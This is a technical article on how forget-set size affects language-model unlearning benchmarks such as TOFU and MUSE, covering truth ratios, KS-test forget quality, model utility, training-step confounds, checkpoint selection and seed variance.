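# Forget-set size as an evaluation axis in language model unlearning benchmarks

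## What a size sweep measures

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a trained model. For a language model, that data might be a private person's details, a copyrighted novel, or outdated facts. Some of the pressure to remove it is legal. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites deletion rights under European, Californian and Canadian privacy law, and newspapers' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft over copyrighted content. It also cites a €15 million fine that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which a court later overturned.

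Deleting a source record does not remove what a language model learned from it. Shi Zenglin, a professor at Hefei University of Technology, explained to 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, that a language model is not a database. Training on a conversation that links someone to a birthday writes the link into the model's parameters, and the model can produce the date in a new conversation even after the app has erased the original one.

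The *forget set* is the examples whose influence the model should lose, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data, on which performance should hold up. The clean way to remove the forget set's influence is to train a new model on the retain set alone. Xu and colleagues therefore define exact unlearning as a procedure that yields the same distribution of models as retraining would, over all the randomness of training. Matching a retrained model's outputs on a finite list of prompts is not enough to meet this definition.

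Retraining from scratch is too expensive for large models. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe an earlier attempt to reduce the expense, SISA training, which splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each. A deletion request then requires retraining only the sub-models that saw the data. SISA needs a special pipeline from the start and a lot of storage, and it rarely suits a modern language model. The remaining option is approximate unlearning, usually a short period of extra training on the finished model that should produce roughly the model retraining would have.

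It is hard to check whether an unlearned model matches one retrained without the forget set, because retraining takes too much compute. Benchmarks instead fine-tune a pretrained model on a small body of new text, which takes little compute. The experimenter fine-tunes one copy on all of the text to get the *untouched model*, which has undergone no unlearning, and a second copy on the same text minus the forget set to get the *reference model*. An unlearning method then starts from the untouched model, and its result should resemble the reference model.

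*Confess What You Know* (2026) notes that injecting invented facts makes the forget set match what the model has memorized, which helps reproducibility but differs from how private data leaks in practice. A real deletion request does not come with a list of the training examples it concerns.

### TOFU and MUSE

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each one, 4,000 in all, from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations. Because the authors are invented, the model could have learned about them only from fine-tuning, which raised the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98. The benchmark has three forget sets, forget01, forget05 and forget10, which cover 2, 10 and 20 authors. It also requires that the computation an unlearning method uses grow only in proportion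 to the size of the forget set.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, and much more of it than TOFU. One half of the benchmark consists of BBC news articles from after August 2023, divided at random. In the other half, the forget set is the Harry Potter books and the retain set is material from a fan wiki about them, so the model should forget the novels but keep the general lore. For each half, they chose a base model that had not seen the forget set in pretraining. They score unlearning on six criteria: verbatim reproduction, answers to questions about the text, detectable traces that the text was in the training data, performance on the retain set, behaviour under repeated requests, and scalability. Scalability is how a score changes as the forget set grows, which they measured on the news articles from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of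 a word). By their count, all of TOFU has about 0.15 million tokens.

A *size sweep* runs the same unlearning test on forget sets of different sizes. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a shared code library for unlearning tests, describes splits of different sizes as a way to assess how well a method handles larger deletion requests. The paper lists TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and used benchmarks in the field. WMDP targets hazardous knowledge that off-the-shelf models already have.

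MUSE and TOFU use different scales. MUSE measures retained ability by the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on retained material. TOFU uses two summary scores, forget quality and model utility, which both depend partly on the truth ratio.

### The truth ratio

A model can stop reciting an answer and still favour it over the alternatives. The truth ratio is there to catch this. For a question *q*, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase *ã* of the right answer and five wrong answers *â* in a similar form, and compute

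$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where |*a*| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers do not lose simply by being long. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

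Suppose a question asks what the mother of Ottla Brenning, an invented novelist, does for a living. The paraphrased right answer is "The mother of Ottla Brenning is a glazier", and the five wrong answers replace "glazier" with "baker", "pilot", "nurse", "tailor" and "surveyor". If the right answer has eight tokens, one for each word, and the untouched model gives it a probability of 0.0168, the eighth root of that probability is 0.60. If the same calculation gives 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 for the wrong answers, their average is 0.30 and the truth ratio is 0.30/0.60, or 0.50. The table compares this model with two other imaginary ones.

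| Model | Right answer, per token | Wrong answers, average | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Broken, outputs gibberish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The reference model was not trained on anything about Brenning, so it assigns about the same probability to Brenning being a glazier as to Brenning being a baker. The broken model assigns every sentence the same low probability, and on this question its output is closer to the reference model's than the original model's is.

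Published truth ratios use different formulas, so anyone comparing them should check which one was used. A user pointed out in the GitHub thread *The implementation of Truth Ratio and Probability is different from the definition* that TOFU's released code takes a geometric mean over the wrong answers, while the paper uses an arithmetic mean. *GUARD* (2025) gives the geometric version as the definition. For Brenning, the geometric mean lowers the ratio only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. But if the model gave the surveyor a probability of only 0.001, the arithmetic version would give 0.43 and the geometric one 0.17. Dorna and colleagues use a third form, the right answer's probability divided by the sum of right and wrong, which moves in the opposite direction. Under this form, Brenning scores 0.67 on the untouched model and 0.53 on the reference model. None of these forms is wrong, but a sweep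 has to use the same one throughout.

### Forget quality

One might expect a model that has forgotten to have a truth ratio near 1 on every question. Real ignorance is messier, since some wrong answers sound more plausible than the right one and some less. TOFU therefore compares whole distributions. The experimenter computes the truth ratio of every question in the forget set twice, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference model, and draws the cumulative distribution of each set of ratios: for every value *x*, the share of questions at or below it. The KS distance, the statistic of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, is the largest vertical gap between the two curves,

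$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|$$

If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios lie at or below 0.6 and only 30% of the reference model's do, the gap at that point is 0.4. Forget quality is the p-value of the test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. The rejection rule that Maini and colleagues give for *n* and *m* questions works out to

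$$p \approx 2\exp\left(-\frac{2nm}{n+m}\,D^2\right)$$

with 1 as the ceiling. A high value means that the test cannot tell the two models apart, which counts as good forgetting; a low one means that it can. (The number of questions sits in the exponent, so the same gap gives a smaller p-value on a larger forget set.) Many papers report the base-10 logarithm, on which 0 is perfect and −5 means a p-value of one in a hundred thousand.

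Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles one particular reference model, and absence of knowledge is only part of that resemblance. Using Llama-2-7B, Maini and colleagues compared reference models made for different splits on forget-set questions that none of the models had seen, and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99, as expected. Comparing the model before unlearning with the forget10 reference model gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹. The plain pretrained model had never seen any of the invented authors, yet it scored only 0.003 against the same reference model, below the usual threshold of 0.05. This is presumably because it had also missed the fine-tuning on the other 180 authors.

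Forget quality can also improve when a model has forgotten nothing. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, unlearned 1% of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B. The logarithm of forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced forget-set answers word for word. The model would still clearly fail the 0.05 threshold, but someone ranking methods by improvement might have passed it.

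### Model utility

The second score covers what the model should keep. It draws on three sets of questions at increasing distance from the forget set: the invented authors in the retain set, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set Maini and colleagues take three measurements. They are the probability of the right answer, the ROUGE-L recall of the model's own answer (how much of the correct wording it recovers, in order), and the truth ratio turned round as max(0, 1 − *R*), so that higher is better. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers:

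$$\text{MU} = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}$$

One very low score sharply lowers a harmonic mean. If all nine scores are 0.60, model utility is 0.60. If one of them, say the wording score on the retain set, falls to 0.01 while the other eight stay the same, the ordinary average falls only to 0.53, but the harmonic mean falls to 9 / (8/0.60 + 1/0.01), or 0.08. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for this reason. The drawback is that someone reading a sweep can't tell from a model utility near zero whether the model has lost one ability or all of them.

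TOFU needs both scores because of the broken model in the table. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may give right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities and so earn a high forget quality. This happens often enough to matter, though not always. A Llama with random weights scored only about 10⁻¹⁹ in their own checks, perhaps because its ratios bunch together where the reference model's spread out. The problem also occurs outside TOFU. Shi's team, working with models that also take images, found that one unlearned model repeated a single word when asked which city a person lived in, and gave the same word when asked the colour of someone's hair in a photograph. Shi told 王 that such a model could get an excellent mark if it were scored only on the secrets it didn't disclose.

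Later work has found further gaps in the standard tests. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which the standard tests suggested successful forgetting, but changed questions and strategic prompts gave different results. The two TOFU scores are still used, for example in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), and most published size sweeps on TOFU report these scores.

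### The question

Three families of methods recur in those sweeps. Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats forget-set answers as rejected ones and makes smaller updates for those it has already suppressed. Representation methods, of which representation misdirection (RMU) is the best known, steer the model's internal activations towards a fixed random vector on forget-set text. Any of these methods can include a retain term, an added loss that trains the model to keep its behaviour on retained data.

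The first results on TOFU differed by forget-set size. When Maini and colleagues removed 1% of the data, or two invented authors, from Llama-2-7B with four simple methods, including gradient ascent, model utility looked stable and forget quality never rose above 0.01. With larger forget sets, some models reached high forget quality but were unusable. A developer would have concluded that the methods were harmless but too weak after testing only on two authors, or that they were destructive after testing only on twenty. Part of this difference may come from the measurement rather than the methods, since a larger forget set also brings more training steps, a different reference model and a stricter statistical test. It therefore remains to be determined whether a method that works on a small forget set also works on a large one, and whether these benchmarks can show it.

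## Setting up a sweep

Moving from forget01 to forget10 multiplies the number of authors by ten, and it also makes the training run about ten times as long. Maini and colleagues run every unlearning method for five epochs (passes over the forget set) with a batch size of 32. An optimizer step is one update of the model's weights from one batch, so

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{question-answer pairs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

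For forget01 this gives 5 × 40 / 32, or about 6 steps. The table lists the other quantities that change with the split.

| | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors to forget | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Question-answer pairs to forget | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| Optimizer steps in five epochs | about 6 | about 31 | about 62 |
| Share of the forget set in one batch | 80% | 16% | 8% |
| Pairs in the retain set | 3,960 | 3,800 | 3,600 |
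| Retained pairs drawn in five epochs | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of the retain set those draws reach | 5% | 23% | 43% |

With 40 pairs and a batch size of 32, eight pairs are left over, and training scripts differ in how they handle them. A script that uses a separate step for leftover pairs takes 10, 35 and 65 steps, so reading the step count from the training log is safer than computing it.

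The number of training steps limits how far the model's weights can move. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, rescales each update by recent gradient size, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the scale of the loss. At TOFU's learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a weight can move by about 6 × 10⁻⁵ on forget01 and 6 × 10⁻⁴ on forget10. If model utility falls further on forget10, the additional steps alone may explain it.

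The share of the forget set in each batch also differs. A forget01 batch holds most of the set, so almost every step acts on almost every answer. On forget10, a given answer comes up about once in twelve steps, and the steps in between update the model on other authors' answers.

The rows on retained pairs matter only for methods with a retain term. Maini and colleagues draw one random retained pair for every forget-set pair, to keep the computation proportional to the size of the forget set. This keeps the two kinds of data balanced at every size, but the retain term covers 5% of the retain set on forget01 and 43% on forget10 (if the draws are independent). TOFU reserves 400 retained pairs for evaluation, according to Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), who introduced NPO in *Negative Preference Optimization*. A forget01 run would draw from these pairs about 20 times, and a forget10 run about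 220 times. A larger forget set therefore trains the model more often on answers that count towards model utility, which partly offsets the harm from the longer run.

This effect is greatest in the tests that Zhang and colleagues added beyond TOFU's own splits. When they forget 90% of the data, the 400 reserved pairs are the whole retain set. If one retained pair is drawn for each forget-set pair, the model would see each of these 400 pairs about 90 times over their ten epochs.

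Each forget-set size also has its own reference model. This difference probably matters least, because reference models for different splits gave similar truth ratios on questions none of them had seen.

### One draw of authors per size

TOFU supplies one forget set at each of three sizes. Maini and colleagues ran one of their checks on the questions common to all three sets, so the sets share at least some authors. Comparing the questions in the released files would show whether the sets are fully nested, with both forget01 authors among the ten in forget05 and all ten of those among the twenty in forget10. If they are, the experimenter can score the same 40 questions at every size and find out whether the model forgets two authors equally well when it also has to forget eighteen others.

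Even with nested splits, a sweep with only one draw per size can't separate the effect of forget-set size from the effect of which authors are in the set. Suppose the two authors in forget01 write beekeeping manuals and resemble nobody else in the dataset, while forget10 adds several crime novelists from Oslo, and other Oslo crime novelists are in the retain set. Unlearning forget10 would then do more damage to the model's knowledge of the retained authors than unlearning forget01, even if size had no effect.

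There is some evidence that resemblance to the forget set matters. Maini and colleagues applied gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with a retain term, to forget05 and tracked the wording scores. As the score on the forget set fell, the score on retained invented authors also dropped sharply, while the score on real authors fell less and the score on world facts hardly changed.

Results on the smallest split depend most on which authors are drawn. If the difficulty of forgetting an author has a standard deviation of *σ*, the average difficulty has a standard deviation across draws of 0.71*σ* for two authors and 0.22*σ* for twenty, so a surprising result on forget01 alone is weak evidence about the effect of forget-set size.

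The remedy is to draw authors several times at each size, but this is harder with the truth ratio, which requires a paraphrased answer and five wrong answers for each question. When Zhang and colleagues moved to forget sets above 10%, they kept computing the truth ratio from the forget10 questions because newly written answers might have differed in style. Those questions are enough for repeated small draws, since the twenty forget10 authors can be split into ten pairs or two groups of ten. A second draw of twenty would require new paraphrases and wrong answers.

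### Fixed epochs, fixed steps or separate tuning

When the number of pairs in the formula rises, the number of epochs, the number of steps or the batch size must also change. The experimenter has to choose which, and that choice determines what the sweep measures.

TOFU runs five epochs at every forget-set size, so a larger forget set means more training steps. This design suits a developer who has one recipe and wants to know what will happen when a larger deletion request arrives. It doesn't show whether any extra damage comes from the additional authors in the forget set or from the additional steps.

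Fixing the number of steps makes every run the same length. With 30 steps at every size, the model goes through forget01 24 times, forget05 4.8 times and forget10 2.4 times. This design addresses the narrower question of whether a run of a given length does more damage, or achieves less forgetting, when its examples cover more people. However, the model sees each answer in forget10 only a tenth as often as each answer in forget01, so poor forgetting on forget10 could simply mean too few repetitions.

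The original TOFU results show why both are worth running. All four simple methods looked too weak on forget01, so Maini and colleagues ran Phi-1.5, a smaller model, for ten epochs to see whether more training would help. No method crossed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. But ten epochs on 40 pairs is only about 12 steps, well short of the 31 that forget05 gets in five epochs, so the methods may still have had too little training. Zhang and colleagues also used ten epochs, with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and some of the simple methods crossed the threshold on forget01.

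One long run at each forget-set size is enough to compare sizes at both equal steps and equal epochs if the experimenter evaluates the model along the way. The learning rate must stay constant after a short warm-up of the same number of steps in every run. This does not work with the schedule of Zhang and colleagues, who lower the learning rate steadily after the first epoch. At step 12, the learning rate is still nearly full in a 125-step run but almost zero in a 12-step run. The experimenter can also scale the batch with the forget set, using 4, 20 and 40 pairs, which gives ten steps per epoch on every split. Epochs and steps then both stay fixed, but updates on the small sets are noisier.

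A sixty-step run on forget01 breaks TOFU's rule that computation should grow in proportion to the forget set. That seems acceptable in an experiment about size, and Maini and colleagues concede that a strictly linear budget is perhaps not the best choice. They wanted forgetting one person to take very little computation.

In the remaining design, the experimenter tunes the settings separately for each size and compares the best results. This suits a developer who will retune the method for each request and wants to know how well it can perform. Maini and colleagues instead tried a few learning rates and used 10⁻⁵ at all three sizes, although a rate that suits 62 steps may well be too low for 6. Zhang and colleagues did retune for their largest sets, raising the weight on the retain term from 1 to 5 when forgetting half of the data and to 12 when forgetting 90%. Such a sweep can make a method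 look insensitive to size when retuning has only hidden the sensitivity, so the chosen settings are part of the result.

Dorna and colleagues argue against tuning on any score that needs a reference model, because a developer with a real deletion request would not have one. They therefore exclude forget quality and tune on a combination of utility and how much forget-set text the model still has memorized. They allot 27 trials to each method. For NPO, the trials cover three learning rates, three weights on the retain term and three values of the setting that controls how soon the method weakens its updates. Because they published the ranges, readers can see that the grid listed for gradient difference has only 20 combinations.

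A score without a reference model can reward forgetting too much. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight tuned methods on forget10 twice, using the same models each time. The first ranking combined memory, utility and a set of privacy scores, which measure how closely the model's traces of the forget set match the reference model's. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, came first with 0.53, and gradient difference came last with 0.009. Without the privacy scores, gradient difference rose to first with 0.87 and SimNPO fell to sixth with 0.49. In a sweep with separate tuning, the choice of score could affect results at every size in this way, possibly by different amounts.

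### Which checkpoint counts

An unlearning run produces a series of models, and the three main sources of size sweeps differ in which ones they report. Maini and colleagues plot the whole trajectory over five epochs, so a reader who wants a single result will usually take the last point. Zhang and colleagues train for ten epochs and plot each method at the epoch where its forget quality is highest. In MUSE, Lee and colleagues stop at the first epoch where utility on the retain set falls below the reference model's, or use the tenth epoch if that never happens.

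In a hypothetical run of two methods on the same forget set, the untouched model has a utility of 0.62 and the reference model has a utility of 0.60.

| Epoch | Method A, forget quality | Method A, utility | Method B, forget quality | Method B, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.001 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
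| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Method A looks destructive, excellent, or harmless but weak, depending on the rule for choosing the epoch. At the last epoch, A has collapsed and B is clearly better. At peak forget quality, A (epoch 2) beats B (epoch 5) by 0.30 to 0.12 and loses only 0.02 in utility. Under the MUSE rule, A stops at epoch 1 and B at epoch 4, both with a utility of 0.59, but only B has passed the 0.05 threshold.

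The last epoch is an arbitrary place to stop if utility or forget quality reverses direction during unlearning. Maini and colleagues saw such reversals with gradient difference and with a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know. Utility fell steeply and then recovered, while forget quality rose and then declined.

Choosing the peak favours methods that pass through a good state briefly, and a developer without a reference model could not find that state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for gradient ascent, reporting that the right stopping time varies between cases with no clear pattern. The effect of choosing the peak also depends on forget-set size, because they evaluated forget01 after every step but the larger splits only after every epoch, which is about 6 steps on forget05 and 12 on forget10. On forget01, gradient ascent peaked at the sixth step and then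 declined sharply. A peak that lasts three steps would show up on forget01 but could fall between checkpoints on forget10, so the reported peaks for the larger splits may be too low.

The MUSE rule depends on the gap between the untouched model's utility and the reference model's, which can be very small. On the standard news articles, the untouched model scores 55.2 and the reference model 55.0, so a loss of just over 0.2 points ends the run. On the Harry Potter books, the untouched model starts at 66.9, already below the reference model's 74.5, so the run ends after one epoch unless unlearning raises utility by 7.6 points. Lee and colleagues check utility only once per epoch, so it can fall well below the reference score before they stop. A larger forget set means more steps between checks in which this can happen.

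A rule based on the untouched model would avoid some of these problems. When Dorna and colleagues test the reliability of unlearning scores, they discard any model that has lost more than 20% of its utility, reasoning that nobody would use it. A sweep could take the last checkpoint within that limit at every size. In the invented run, this gives epoch 2 for method A and epoch 5 for method B, the same as the peak rule, but a developer could apply it to a real request.

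### Seeds

Fine-tuning and unlearning both involve chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, separate the two sources. A training seed fixes the randomness in making the untouched model, and an unlearning seed fixes the randomness in the unlearning run. Researchers commonly make one untouched model and unlearn from it several times. With *I* untouched models and *J* unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

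$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Extra unlearning runs from the same untouched model reduce only the variance due to the unlearning seed. If the variance between untouched models is 4 and the variance between unlearning runs is 1, the mean of ten runs from one model has a variance of 4.1, while the mean of one run from each of ten models has a variance of 0.5. Averaging over many unlearning seeds can therefore make a result look precise even though it describes only one untouched model.

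Most of the evidence that training seeds matter comes from image classifiers. Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 models per task and ran unlearning ten times from each. For most methods, the choice of model accounted for more of the variation than the unlearning run, but the unlearning run accounted for more with a method that gives the forgotten images random labels. In a much smaller language-model test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU with five training seeds and unlearned forget01 once from each. For gradient ascent and some other methods, results from individual seeds spanned nearly the whole possible range of both forget quality and model utility. With only one unlearning run per model, the test can't separate the effect of the training seed from that of the unlearning run, and the forget01 results can't be used to infer how large the variation would be on forget10. But the spread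 is wide enough that readers can learn very little from a single forget01 result for gradient ascent.

Lanyon and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed budget. The best number of unlearning runs per untouched model is

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}} \times \frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{cost of unlearning}}}$$

rounded up. Fine-tuning on all 4,000 pairs takes 625 steps, so if the variances are equal and only steps count, the formula gives ten runs per model for forget01, five for forget05 and four for forget10. Evaluation counts as part of the cost of unlearning and often takes far longer than six steps, so the practical numbers are lower, and a single run per model is often reasonable.

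Both formulas assume a fixed forget set. The choice of authors adds separate variance, which shrinks only as more forget sets are drawn. A sweep with twenty seeds and one draw per size therefore gives a precise estimate only for those particular authors.

### A run sheet

A sound sweep is practical for a model with a billion parameters. Lanyon and colleagues needed about ten minutes to fine-tune one on TOFU. The untouched models do not depend on the forget set, so the same five can be used for every size and draw. Three sizes with three draws each need nine reference models, which brings the total to 14 fine-tuning runs that take less than two and a half hours. Each unlearning method then takes 45 runs, not counting tuning.

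1. Compare the questions in the released splits and record which authors they share.
2. Draw the authors at least three times at each size. Use the forget10 authors for the smaller draws, and generate new paraphrases and wrong answers for the extra draws of twenty.
3. Make about five untouched models with different training seeds, and a reference model for every forget set.
4. Run the sweep with fixed epochs, and repeat at least the smallest and largest sizes with fixed steps. Report the steps taken, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the number of retained pairs drawn.
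5. Evaluate after every step on sets of about 40 pairs, and every five or six steps on larger ones.
6. Choose the checkpoint rule before the first run, apply it at every size, and publish the full trajectories.
7. Give every method the same number of tuning trials at every size. Report the ranges, the score used for tuning and the settings chosen.
8. Show every run separately. An average of p-values can mislead, since four runs at 0.001 and one at 0.5 average to 0.10, which is above the threshold that four of the five runs failed.

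## Comparing forget quality between sizes

Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test between the unlearned model and a reference model, so it depends on the number of questions as well as on how far apart the two models are. The test uses one truth ratio per question from each model, so each model contributes 40 on forget01, 200 on forget05 and 400 on forget10. If a method leaves the two models equally far apart on all three splits, its forget quality still gets worse as the forget set grows.

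Both models answer the same *n* questions, so the earlier formula simplifies to

$$p \approx 2\exp(-nD^2) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad D \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{n}}$$

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, gives the same approximation for forget quality. The approximation works well when *p* is small but fails when *p* is close to 1. For 40 questions and a KS distance of 0.125, it gives 1.07, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The full series gives 0.91.

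A distance of 0.125 means that the two cumulative curves differ by 5 questions in 40, 25 in 200 or 50 in 400 at the point where they are furthest apart. For each *n*, the table gives the forget quality at that distance and some other quantities.

| | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per model | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| Forget quality at a distance of 0.125 | 0.91 | 0.088 | 0.004 |
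| Largest distance that passes 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Average distance from chance alone | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Lowest possible forget quality | 1.9 × 10⁻²³ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻²³⁹ |

A method with the same distance at every size looks nearly perfect on two authors, passes narrowly on ten and clearly fails on twenty. If a paper printed only the second row, the method would seem to get worse as the forget set grows.

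Smaller differences can mislead in the same way. *Nullify* (2026), which steers a model's activations without further training, reports a forget quality of 0.96 on forget05 and 0.58 on forget10. With 200 and 400 questions respectively, these values correspond to distances of about 0.050 and 0.055, so the method came almost equally close to the reference model on both sets, although the drop in forget quality looks substantial.

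At a given distance, a larger *n* can only lower the p-value. The test alone can therefore make forget quality fall between forget01 and forget10, but a rise must reflect a smaller distance. In the first TOFU results, forget quality never exceeded 0.01 on forget01, while some models scored well on larger sets. A score below 0.01 on forget01's 40 questions means a distance of at least 0.36, and a score above 0.05 on forget10 means a distance of about 0.1 or less. Models that reached the higher score had moved closer to the reference model's truth ratios, though many of them were unusable.

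The problem also disappears when every size uses the same questions, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests above 10%.

### The untouched model at three sizes

The clearest demonstration comes from models before any unlearning. *OFMU* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) proposes a method that alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and repairing the model on the retain set. The paper compares it with six other methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, on all three TOFU splits, using the chat version of Llama-2-7B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. It reports the mean and standard deviation of five runs, and its tables also include results for the model before unlearning.

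| Untouched model | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, forget quality | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Llama-2-7B, KS distance | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, forget quality | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Llama-3.2-1B, KS distance | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The papers report the p-values but not the distances, which are converted from the p-values here and in the comparisons that follow.

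For Llama-2-7B before any unlearning, forget quality falls by a factor of about 10²¹ between forget01 and forget10, even though the distance shrinks slightly, from 0.43 to 0.38. An unlearning method that had no effect would produce the same pattern, and on a logarithmic plot it would appear to get much worse as the forget set grows.

The table also shows that passing on the smallest split takes little forgetting. The untouched Llama-3.2-1B starts at a distance of 0.36 on forget01 and only has to fall to 0.30 to pass the 0.05 threshold. On forget10 it starts at almost the same distance, 0.35, but has to fall to 0.10. A method that passes on forget01 and fails on forget10 may therefore have reduced the distance more on forget10.

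### Complete separation

Some very low published scores differ greatly between forget-set sizes but indicate the same degree of failure. In Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's tables, for example, gradient ascent scores around 10⁻¹¹⁹ on forget05 and 10⁻²³⁹ on forget10, for both models.

The KS distance cannot exceed 1, which it reaches when every truth ratio from one model is lower than every truth ratio from the other. To find the p-value at that point, pool the 2*n* ratios and sort them. If both models drew their ratios from the same distribution, every way of choosing which *n* of the sorted ratios belong to the first model would be equally likely. Only two of those choices separate the models completely, one with the first model at the bottom and one with it at the top, so

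$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

With three questions per model there are 20 possible choices, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Such a test could never reject anything at the 0.05 level. With 40, 200 and 400 questions, the formula gives the values in the last row of the first table. A score near 10⁻¹¹⁹ on forget05 and one near 10⁻²³⁹ on forget10 are both the lowest scores the test can give, and nobody can tell from them whether the damage was worse on twenty authors than on ten. (The exponential approximation is useless this far down. At a distance of 1 it gives about 10⁻⁸⁷ for 200 questions.)

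Once two sets of truth ratios no longer overlap, moving them further apart changes neither the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance nor the p-value. Neither number shows which model has the higher ratios. An untouched model usually has lower ratios than the reference model because it still assigns higher probability to the right answers. A heavily damaged model can have higher or lower ratios than the reference model.

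The exact test can produce only certain p-values, which makes it possible to check published ones. With *n* questions per model, the distance must be a whole number *h* divided by *n*, and for small p-values

$$p = \frac{2\binom{2n}{n-h}}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

The lowest possible forget quality on forget05 is 1.94 × 10⁻¹¹⁹, and the next lowest is about 7.8 × 10⁻¹¹⁷, 400 times higher. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report a mean of 1.84 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ and a standard deviation of 0.07 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ for gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B. These cannot be the mean and standard deviation of five exact tests on 200 questions, because the mean is below the minimum and five runs near the minimum would either be identical or have a far larger spread.

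Their untouched models have a similar problem. Adjacent possible p-values for these models differ by a factor of more than two, but the printed standard deviations for Llama-2-7B are only 2% to 6% of the means. It seems safest to use the order of magnitude of these scores and ignore the standard deviations. The problem barely affects the distances in the table, since doubling a p-value changes them by at most 0.02.

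### How many questions the test used

Converting a p-value to a distance requires the sample size *n* used in the test, which is not always the size of the forget set. Some evaluations cap the test at 300 questions, which lowers *n* for forget10 but not for the smaller splits.

The original TOFU results appear to cap the number of questions at 300 per model. Maini and colleagues report a p-value of 2.428 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the untouched Llama-2-7B on forget10. An exact test with 300 questions per model gives the same four digits at a distance of 113/300. With 400 questions, the nearest possible values are 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. A second p-value in the same figure, 1.097 × 10⁻¹⁹, matches a distance of 114/300.

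Different question counts explain an apparent disagreement between two papers. The untouched Llama-2-7B scores about 500,000 times higher on forget10 in Maini and colleagues' test than in Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's. The first test used 300 questions and the second used 400, and with those counts the approximation gives a distance of 0.38 for both. A reader who assumed 400 questions for both would get 0.33 for the first and might conclude that its model had memorized the authors less thoroughly.

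With 300 questions, the largest distance that passes the 0.05 threshold is 0.11, and the lowest possible score is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹. Forget10 scores that go no lower than about 10⁻¹⁷⁹ therefore suggest that the evaluation was capped at 300 questions.

Setting aside questions for tuning could also reduce *n*. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) hold out 15% of their evaluation data to choose settings, which would leave 340 of the 400 questions on forget10. But their score for the untouched Llama-3.2-1B, 1.12 × 10⁻¹⁹, matches a distance of 132/400 and no possible distance with 340 questions, so that test probably used all 400.

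### Checking the OFMU figures against other runs

Rezaei and colleagues also provide a check on the OFMU comparison. Their method fine-tunes an earlier checkpoint on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight change from the final model. They run the competing methods using the library that Dorna and colleagues published. They report most of their forget quality results in an appendix because they found the score "highly sensitive" and often too low for clear comparison.

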